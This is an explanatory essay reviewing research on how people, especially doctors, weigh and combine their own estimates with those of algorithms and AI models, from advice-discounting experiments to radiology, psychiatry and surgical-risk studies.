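The benefit of averaging must be especially hard to notice with probabilities. A patient either dies or survives, so the outcome is 100% or 0%, and two forecasts of the risk of death, say 8% and 2%, can't fall on opposite sides of it. If the patient survives, the 2% was closer than the average of 5%, and if the patient dies, the 8% was closer. In every case, one of the two sources looks better than the average. The forecasts may still fall on opposite sides of the death rate among similar patients, but doctors see that rate only if they keep records of many cases. Anyone who learns from one patient at a time will tend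 to conclude that they should pick the right source rather than average the two.

Soll and Larrick's PAR model (2009) describes when choosing one of two estimates is better than averaging them. The letters stand for the probability that the judge can tell which source is more accurate, the difference in the sources' ability, and the redundancy of their estimates. Choosing does well when one source is much better, the judge knows which, and both share the same errors. Otherwise, averaging is usually better.

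In the earlier example, the surgeon's typical error is 12 minutes and the model's is 8. If two sources' errors are independent, averaging is more accurate than using the better source alone as long as the larger squared error is less than three times the smaller. Here the ratio is 144 to 64, or 2.25, so averaging is more accurate than the model alone. Once the correlation between the errors is above 0.25, the model alone is more accurate, but people can only take advantage of this if they know which source is better. If they pick the model only three times in four, their mean squared error is 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 144 = 84, and averaging is more accurate until the correlation reaches 0.67.

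The PAR model leaves out people who give one source more weight without ignoring the other. Bednarik and Schultze show that such weighting can still work quite well when people misjudge the sources' relative accuracy. Suppose the surgeon overrates their own accuracy relative to the model's by a factor of three, and so believes that the model's squared error is a third larger than their own. They would give the model a weight of 43% instead of the ideal 69%. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate would be off by 7.7 minutes, still better than the model alone. If the surgeon instead used only the source they believed was better, they would ignore the model and be off by 12 minutes.

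### Do people discount advice because they can't see its reasons?

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Of the explanations for discounting, this one applies most directly to numbers given without reasons.

If people discounted advice only because they can't see the reasons behind it, they would easily give up their own gut estimates. An anaesthetist who can't say why the risk is 8% has hardly more access to the reasons for that estimate than to the reasons for the model's. Discounting should also disappear when people can see exactly what evidence the adviser has. Experiments have tested both predictions, and neither has held up well.

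Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that neither of two explanations was enough to account for why people discount advice. One is that people can consult their own reasons but not the adviser's, and the other is that they overrate their own ability. Removing the cues on which participants had based their first estimate, so that they could no longer consult their reasons, did not make them discount advice less. Participants did overrate themselves, but they gave advice too little weight even after the researchers allowed for this.

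Soll and Mannes also asked people to combine two estimates made by others. People tended to average these, but often ignored advice when revising an estimate of their own, even though the feedback about past accuracy was identical in both cases. A hospital without a formula might therefore do better to have a second doctor, who has not yet formed an opinion, combine the anaesthetist's number with the model's.

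In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people favour an answer because they have reasons for it or because they believe it is theirs. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers next to another person's and could revise it. For one country, the researchers secretly swapped the labels. Someone who had guessed 65 years for Brazil would read that they had guessed 76 and that another participant had guessed 65. Participants who didn't notice the swap favoured the number they believed was theirs over the one they had originally given. In the first experiment, the analysis excluded the 23% who said afterwards that they had noticed.

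Putting participants under time pressure didn't reduce the effect. This is some evidence against the objection that they invented reasons for the false answer on the spot, because time pressure should make that harder. A stronger objection is that few people have firm reasons for a guess about Brazil. An anaesthetist who has just examined a patient would probably notice if someone changed their estimate from 8% to 3%.

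The second prediction fails even more clearly. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people in Chennai guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Each person drew some balls and could learn what their partner had drawn. A partner's draw is as informative as one's own, so both should influence the guess equally. The table shows how much less people responded to their partner's draws.

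| How people learned of the partner's draws | Shortfall in response |
|---|---|
| Talking to the partner | 54% |
| The experimenter told them | 87% |
| The experimenter told them, then they talked | 46% |
| Sitting beside the partner and watching | 41% |

The participants who watched saw all of their partner's evidence and still undervalued it. In an online version with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, the shortfall was 17%. It fell to 4%, too small to distinguish from zero, when participants no longer had to click a button to make their "own" draws. Even a click seems to make evidence feel more important. Of the online participants, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, yet these people responded 15% less to their partner's.

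So a doctor may stick to a gut estimate they can't defend, and an explanation from the model may not change that. But the urn experiments are very different from clinical practice, and the large difference between the Chennai and online samples shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

### Can discounting be sensible?

Trouche and colleagues argue that favouring one's own view is a reasonable default until there is a good argument or some sign that the adviser is competent and honest. Advisers have their own interests, so a person who believed everything they heard would be easy to exploit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly points out that people in these experiments also deal with advice in everyday life, where too much trust can have very bad consequences.

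This may explain why the habit exists, but the habit isn't accurate in every setting. In Chennai, partners shared their earnings equally and could watch each other draw, so they had no reason for suspicion. A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients is in a similar position, while one that has only the seller's figures has more reason for caution.

Giving advice a weight below 0.5 is also statistically justified when the judge is more accurate than the adviser. Overlap between their information shifts weight towards whichever of them is more accurate, so it justifies discounting the advice further only if the judge is more accurate.

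### Advice from an algorithm

A 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion". People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more tolerant of their own mistakes and those of other participants. People who hadn't seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or were indifferent, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that later writers often cite the paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

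This is a problem for a hospital that wants doctors to learn from experience with a model. Even a perfectly calibrated model will predict a 2% risk of death for some patients who die, and a doctor may remember those deaths better than the 49 in 50 patients with that prediction who lived.

Logg and colleagues tested whether the stated source of advice alone changes how people use it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, saw the estimate "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

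| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's rank of pop songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Whether two people would be attracted | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Participants relied on the algorithm's advice despite learning almost nothing about how it worked. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and the researchers wrongly expected participants to give less weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people.

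In a further experiment, participants could choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over their own estimate. People who prefer an algorithm to other advisers may still give its advice too little weight. When the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's guesses, participants should have adopted it almost entirely, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34.

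The experiment that most resembles a clinic compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in American national security, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals did. Logg and colleagues conclude that experts lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms.

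That conclusion rests on three events, and the advice about them was poor. The advice gave a 20% chance that Tesla would sell more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla fell short. It gave a 12% chance of new sanctions over a cyber attack and a 54% chance that Britain would start its exit from the European Union by mid-2017, and both happened. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The professionals clearly resisted advice, but three events are too few to show that resisting it is usually a mistake.

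*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile the conflicting results with a meta-analysis of 163 studies and 82,078 people. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. Medicine could easily be a case where people prefer humans, since an anaesthetist who thinks a patient looks worse than the chart suggests is claiming that this individual is different. But the results only show which adviser people prefer, not how much weight they give a number or whether that weight is right.

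### Two ways to average the same weights

Even when researchers measure reliance on advice directly, the result can depend on how they average it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people on a university course to forecast city matters, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. The researchers set the advice in advance and labelled it as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

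| Label | Weight, all rounds pooled | Weight, averaged by person |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's AI system comes first in one column and last in the other. The columns can differ because the pooled figure gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose a person moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 away and 60 units towards advice that is 100 away. The separate weights are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4, but the single weight that best fits both moves is 0.596. The sample was also small, and the margins of error for the pooled weights overlap widely, so neither column is good evidence that people trust one kind of adviser more.

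A later part of the experiment measured how often people obtain advice when doing so takes effort, which most studies don't measure. To see the personal assistant's advice, participants had to type a code within a few seconds. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, but in only 20% when it had ten and they had eight seconds, partly because many people tried and failed. Weights measured in the laboratory describe people who already have the advice in front of them, so they may not apply to a doctor who has to open another program to find the model's number and may never give it any weight.

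### When the AI gives only a verdict

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, ran a much larger experiment on opaque advice. They showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant then gave the verdict "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each with one from before the advice and one from after.

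The AI was right 76.3% of the time. If any belief above 50% counts as "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. Most of them would have done better to copy the AI, but participants left 78.6% of their beliefs unchanged.

The researchers told about half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and that it correctly recognised 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. These figures are enough to apply Bayes' theorem if the AI's mistakes are independent of the participant's. A verdict of "over" multiplies the odds that the person is over 21 by 0.83/0.30, or 2.8, and "under" divides them by 0.70/0.17, or 4.1. The table compares the results with what people did on average.

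| First belief in "over 21" | AI's verdict | Average final belief | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under | 78% | 91% |

People who were unsure changed their estimates much too little. Those who were nearly certain changed theirs more than they should have according to the theorem. This may still have been wise, because the theorem assumes that a belief of 2.5% is justified, and people who are right only 62% of the time probably shouldn't be that certain.

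Telling people the AI's accuracy made almost no difference to how they updated. When asked at the end to estimate that accuracy, people who knew the true figure gave an average of 68%, compared with 67% among those who didn't. This is evidence against the idea that a track record can substitute for reasons. A formula can use the record, but people who only read a summary of it may not change how they weigh the advice.

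Participants also learned little from agreement. On average, people who already gave "over 21" a probability above 62% didn't change it when the AI agreed. By the same theorem, someone at 70% should have gone up to 87%. Kovach and colleagues find that a simple rule describes the average well. People seem to treat "More likely Over 21" as meaning that the probability should be at least 50%. If their belief is above that, they keep it, and if it is below, they move 56% of the way to 50%.

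A verdict makes this kind of response more likely because it gives people no number to move towards. Someone who thinks there's a 60% chance that a person is over 21, and hears the AI say "over 21", can't tell whether it would have put the chance at 51% or 99%. A probability would show that. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how a doctor responds to a model's estimate of a 2% risk, though radiologists who see an AI's probabilities also give them too little weight.

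### The risk of overruling a model

Participants in these experiments could not be sued for ignoring the advice, but a doctor might be. Suppose an anaesthetist estimates a patient's risk of death at 2%, while the model's estimate is 8%. The anaesthetist sends the patient to an ordinary ward, and the patient dies. The hospital has a record of the warning the anaesthetist overruled, and a gut estimate is a poor defence because the anaesthetist can't give a court reasons for it. If the model's estimate had been reassuring and the anaesthetist had followed it, they could at least have pointed to that number.

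Fear of liability could therefore push doctors towards the model, even though people usually discount advice. The effect would be strongest where doctors can't explain why they disagree with the model, whether or not their judgment contains information that the model lacks. Fear of liability could also inflate the estimates that doctors record before seeing the model, because a high number is safer to have on file than a low one. A hospital that combines the two numbers by a written rule would relieve some of this pressure, because doctors would no longer have to decide alone whether to overrule the model.

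## What happens when people see the model's number

The patient needs the doctor's final estimate to be better with the model's number than without it, whatever makes the doctor follow or ignore that number. Hundreds of experiments have tested whether a model's output improves people's judgments, mostly by showing them the output and letting them make the decision.

### The average of 106 experiments

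*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each comparison to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

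On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23). For generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues put the two figures at 0.53 and −0.35 in their 2026 update. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence.

The figure of −0.23 compares the team with whichever side turned out better in that experiment. A hospital may not know in advance which side that will be, so the figure doesn't mean that showing its doctors a model would reduce accuracy. Taking the higher of two measured scores also favours the side that was lucky. Suppose a group of people and an AI both have a true accuracy of 75%, and each measurement is typically off by two points. The higher measurement will average about 76%, so a team that is also 75% accurate will seem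 to have lost a point.

The result also provides little evidence about pooling, because in more than 95% of the human–AI systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

### When the person is the stronger side

The average combines two very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

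Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that produced both results under nearly identical conditions. The researchers kept the participant pool, the interface and the AI's accuracy the same, and changed only the task. Some participants also read descriptions of the AI's accuracy on that type of case.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
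| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The bird result shows clear complementarity, which is hard to explain unless people could tell when the AI was right. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, people would be wrong and the AI right on about 14% of the images. To gain nine percentage points, they would have had to accept the AI's answer on at least 65% of those images, even if it never misled them on the others. There was even more to gain with the hotel reviews, where choosing perfectly between the person's answer and the AI's could have given 88% accuracy. But people who can barely recognise a fake review have little basis for judging when the AI is right.

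Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this explanation, but a simpler one may also contribute. People usually give advice too little weight. This lowers their accuracy only a little when they are better than the AI at the task, but a lot when the AI is better. As models improve, the loss will be large in more experiments unless people also get better at using the models.

### Learning from outcomes

People might use a model better if they could find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether participants could do so. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten papers included any conditions with feedback.

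| Conditions | Comparisons | g against the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 |

Only one of the four averages, −0.31, is clearly different from zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways. The results are a good reason to run such an experiment, but they don't show that feedback would turn a loss into a gain.

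Feedback can also fail to correct a bad model. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found this in two experiments with 223 people who said they were practising physicians. The participants treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

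In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' own choices made the false labels look right. At those rates of treatment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only 48% of the others, because fewer of the others received the drug. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0, yet the physicians gave average ratings of 68 and 47.

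These physicians saw a label instead of a probability, and they knew nothing else about the patients, so they had no gut estimate. Trusting the AI at first was reasonable. But a real hospital could easily have the same problem with feedback. If patients with a high predicted risk get critical care beds and survive because of them, an anaesthetist who watches the outcomes may conclude that the model's risk estimates are too high.

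### Radiologists who saw only a probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on experts who see a probability without reasons. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert trained on 224,316 X-rays, gave a probability for each condition. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

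Each radiologist worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. For each possible finding, the radiologist used a slider to give a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings, a cloudy area in the lung and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

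The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 15 patients under each condition and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks before a patient came up again.
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients with it.

The last two designs show how the AI changed a particular radiologist's estimate for a particular patient.

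Most of these findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists gave their own probabilities from the X-ray and the history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those five experts.

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probability brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it on average, but their accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the experts' answers by 4%. Some of that gain may be because the five experts had read the same history.

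The average effect is small because gains and losses nearly cancel out. Seeing the AI's probability improved radiologists' judgments when that probability was very low and worsened them when it was in the middle of the range. It also improved the judgments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there.

The pattern was similar for the share of wrong treatment decisions, and it remained when the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities. Both checks address a problem with measuring error as the absolute difference between the probability and the answer, which penalises caution. If a finding is present in 30% of similar patients, a radiologist who says 30% has an average error of 0.42, while one who wrongly says 0% has an average error of only 0.30. An AI that made overconfident radiologists more cautious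 could therefore seem to do harm.

### How the radiologists misused the number

Someone who used the AI's probability perfectly would do at least as well with it as without it, on average, for every range of AI probabilities. The radiologists did not, so they must have been making mistakes in how they combined it with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues describe the combination with a formula:

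log odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × radiologist's own log odds.

The AI's evidence is the amount by which its probability should change the log odds. For a perfect reasoner, the weights on the AI's evidence (b) and on the radiologist's own (d) are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the radiologist's knowledge. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, and about a quarter of what it would deserve if the two were independent.

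Underweighting the model's number can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who moves only part of the way in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. The radiologists also made a second mistake, called correlation neglect. They treated the model's number as independent of their own judgment, even though both were based on the same X-ray. This can make a radiologist move in the wrong direction.

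Suppose 20% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 60% while the AI puts it at 40%. If the AI usually gives much higher numbers to patients whom this radiologist puts at 60%, its 40% should lower the radiologist's estimate, and the true risk might be 50%. A radiologist who uses the estimated weights but ignores the overlap between the two judgments would instead go up to 65%, because the AI's 40% is twice the base rate.

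To test this, the researchers used the cases that radiologists had read with and without the AI. They estimated how often a finding was present given the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities, and used other radiologists' readings of the same patients to allow for random variation. They sorted the readings by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who ignored the overlap. The table shows the change in average error after radiologists saw the AI's probability, so a negative number is an improvement.

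| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence seems | Share of readings | Actual change | Predicted if they only underweight | Predicted if they also ignore overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in direction, no stronger than it is | 25% | −0.095 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right in direction, but too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong in direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

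Only the explanation with both mistakes predicts that seeing the AI's number would hurt the radiologists' performance in the cases where it did. It fits the direction of the changes much better than their size, so the radiologists' behavior was probably less regular than the formula suggests. The method also makes the strong assumption that the probabilities a radiologist gives without the AI capture everything that their information and the AI's have in common. Two radiologists can give the same number for different reasons.

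### The case for keeping them apart

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the radiologist or the AI should usually decide a case alone. When the AI gave a finding a very low probability, seeing that number helped the radiologists, but the AI alone was still more accurate. When the probability was intermediate, the radiologists did better without seeing it. Readings with the AI also took about 4% longer.

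The best policy depends on how much a missed finding costs compared with a radiologist's reading, which the researchers put at $10. For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists combined that probability with their own judgment perfectly, the best policy would have them read many more cases with it in view.

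This counts much more against revision than against pooling. In the same data, a logistic regression that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's unaided probability had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues leave such a system for future work because radiologists might change the numbers they report if they knew that a formula would use them.

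The radiologists' estimated weights aren't necessarily typical of other experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study, pathology experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimates and 0.44 to the AI's, and the AI's weight was higher under time pressure. These weights apply to the estimates themselves, so they aren't directly comparable with the radiologists' weights on log odds, but they are far from what we would expect if experts generally ignored the AI.

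### Psychiatrists who changed a quarter of their predictions

*Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (van Dee, Kia and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that was only about as good as the clinicians, whereas the radiologists had a model that was better than most of them. Twelve psychiatrists and twelve trainees each read written information about 22 of 66 patients with a first episode of psychosis. For each patient, they gave the probability of two outcomes ten weeks later: symptomatic remission, meaning that the main symptoms had become mild, and functional remission, meaning only mild difficulties in daily life. They then saw the model's prediction and how certain it was, and could change their own.

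Clinicians changed about a quarter of their predictions after seeing the model's number. Some changed none, and one changed 77%. The changes went in the right direction about as often as in the wrong one, so accuracy stayed about the same.

| Share of correct predictions | Clinicians before | Clinicians after | Model alone | Average of clinician and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic remission | 52% | 51% | 50% | 54% |
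| Functional remission | 72% | 72% | 79% | 79% |

The last column shows how averaging each clinician's first probability with the model's would have performed. For functional remission, the average was as accurate as the model, and using it didn't require knowing beforehand that the model was more accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians, who could choose when to follow the model, gained no accuracy. For symptomatic remission, the two-point gain is too small to mean much with 66 patients.

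But neither the clinicians nor the model forecast well. For symptomatic remission, both had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The model's published results imply that only 8 of the 66 patients reached functional remission. Giving every patient a 12% chance would have scored 0.11, while the clinicians and the model both scored 0.17. Their forecasts still contained some information about which patients would do well, so recalibrating them might have helped more than combining them.

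The study is better evidence about how clinicians choose than about how much a good model could help. With a stronger model, most of the changes clinicians make can be improvements. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they corrected 384 mistakes and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. They accepted the AI's answer in 79% of the cases where it differed from theirs, and 96% of the diagnoses they accepted were correct, so they needed very little skill at choosing when to accept it.

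### Would reasons have helped?

The psychiatrists and radiologists couldn't see why the model gave the number it did. An explanation could help them by showing that the model hadn't taken something into account or had relied on a detail that didn't matter. It could also just make the model more persuasive.

In early experiments, explanations of a model's answer did more to persuade people than to help them judge it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that people working with an AI of similar accuracy did better than either alone, but that explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians a deliberately biased model for diagnosing hospital patients. The model made their diagnoses worse, and showing them pictures of what it had relied on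 did not prevent this.

The meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference. Their 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone in studies with explanations, but the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and those studies may have differed in other ways.

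Trials that compare a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation are more informative. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's prediction and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. Each score averages accuracy on positive and negative cases. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists scored better, 20 scored worse and 22 scored the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

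A small gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people understood the explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of decisions made with and without AI advice, on tasks from skin cancer to fake news. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Suppose an explanation makes people accept the AI's answer in ten more of every 100 disagreements, whether or not it is right. Accuracy rises by 2.1 percentage points from the good advice and falls by 1.3 from the bad, for a net gain of 0.8. An explanation that only persuades people will therefore look helpful if the model is usually right when it disagrees with them, but will lower accuracy if the model is usually wrong.

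To find out whether an explanation does more than persuade, researchers have to count how often people accept the model's advice when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong. Feedback may matter too, because people can't easily learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out when the model was wrong.

### Estimating before or after seeing the model

A hospital also has to decide whether the anaesthetist should give a number before seeing the model's 2%. Estimating first may keep the model from influencing the anaesthetist's judgment. But after committing to 8%, they may be reluctant to change it.

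There is some evidence for both effects. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who answered before seeing an AI's advice were less likely to follow it when it was bad. The paper warns that answering first can also make people resist good advice.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, clinicians scored about the same overall whether the AI gave its opinion first (85%) or second (82%), and the difference could easily be chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. For the final diagnosis and the next steps in care, however, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who saw it second. We would expect this if the AI was more accurate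 than the clinicians, and if forming their own opinion first made clinicians hold on to their mistakes.

So asking for the human estimate first may not make the final decision more accurate, and with a very good model it may make it less accurate. The stronger reason to ask first is to preserve the gut estimate. A hospital that records the 8% first can check it against outcomes, use it in a formula, or give both it and the model's number to someone else.

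Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested a simple version of the last option. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method using judgments people had made without AI in the ten datasets. In every dataset, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who saw both the advice and an explanation. It did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

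The gain came from how each method settled disagreements. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people who saw the advice switched 34% of the time, while the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The AI was right in most disagreements, so the second person got more of them right overall. In every 100 cases, there were about 34 disagreements, of which the second person got 21 right and people who saw the advice got about 17 or 18.

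But following the AI in every disagreement would also have got 21 right. By these averages, the second opinion was no more accurate than the AI alone, and it took a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It could still suit a hospital that won't let software make the final decision, because a person approves every answer with little or no loss of accuracy compared with the AI. The simulation couldn't account for a real second reader knowing that the first reader and the AI had disagreed, which might change how they judged the case.

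## Gut estimates and model scores combined by formula

Fewer studies have recorded both numbers and combined them by formula. Some found a clear gain and others found none.

### Surgical risk

The surgical study by Wong and colleagues is one of the largest tests of this approach in medicine. Surgical teams put each of 22,631 patients in one of six bands for risk of death. The researchers also compared three published risk tools on the same patients. The best was the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), which uses facts such as the patient's age and the urgency of the operation.

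To combine SORT with human judgment, they took the 17,845 patients whose teams had not used a risk tool and fitted a logistic regression with two inputs:

combined log odds = −6.403 + points for the team's band + 0.0403 × SORT's risk in percent.

The table shows the points for each band and the combined risk when SORT's own estimate is 2% or 20%.

| Team's estimate | Points | Combined risk, SORT at 2% | Combined risk, SORT at 20% |
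|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1–2.5% | 1.49 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2.6–5% | 2.37 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 5.1–10% | 3.07 | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 10.1–50% | 4.16 | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| Over 50% | 5.03 | 21.5% | 36.1% |

If SORT's estimate of our invented patient's risk is 2% and the anaesthetist's is 8%, the formula gives 3.7%. This is less than half the anaesthetist's estimate, partly because the teams and SORT both overstated risk and the regression corrected for it.

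The team's estimate has far more influence on the result than SORT's. Moving the team's estimate from the lowest band to 5.1–10% multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 22, while raising SORT's estimate from 2% to 8% multiplies them by only 1.27. This doesn't prove that the teams knew more, because the formula uses SORT's percentage instead of its log odds. A rise from 2% to 8% therefore has the same effect as a rise from 52% to 58%. Half of the patients had a SORT risk of 0.4% or less, and at that end of the scale the formula barely responds to SORT. A version that used log odds might have done better.

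The combination discriminated better than either source alone, with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for SORT and 0.89 for the teams. The gain over SORT was statistically significant (p = 0.021). Part of the gain over the teams may come from their coarse scale, because SORT can break ties between patients the teams placed in the same band.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether the gain would matter for decisions, using net benefit, a measure that adds credit for correct warnings and subtracts a penalty for false ones. If a hospital gives critical care beds to patients with a risk above 5%, one correct warning counts as much as 19 false alarms. The combination had a higher net benefit than SORT alone at almost every threshold. Compared with the teams' own judgment, it helped mostly by correctly lowering the risk estimates for patients who went on to survive, which could free some of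 those beds.

Only 188 of the study's 17,845 patients died, so the points for each band are uncertain. The 22 points for the 5.1–10% band could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 39.

The teams' estimates were also unblinded, although teams that reported using a risk tool were no better at ranking patients (AUROC 0.88). A more serious problem is that a patient judged to be at high risk may get a critical care bed and survive because of it, which makes a good estimate look too high.

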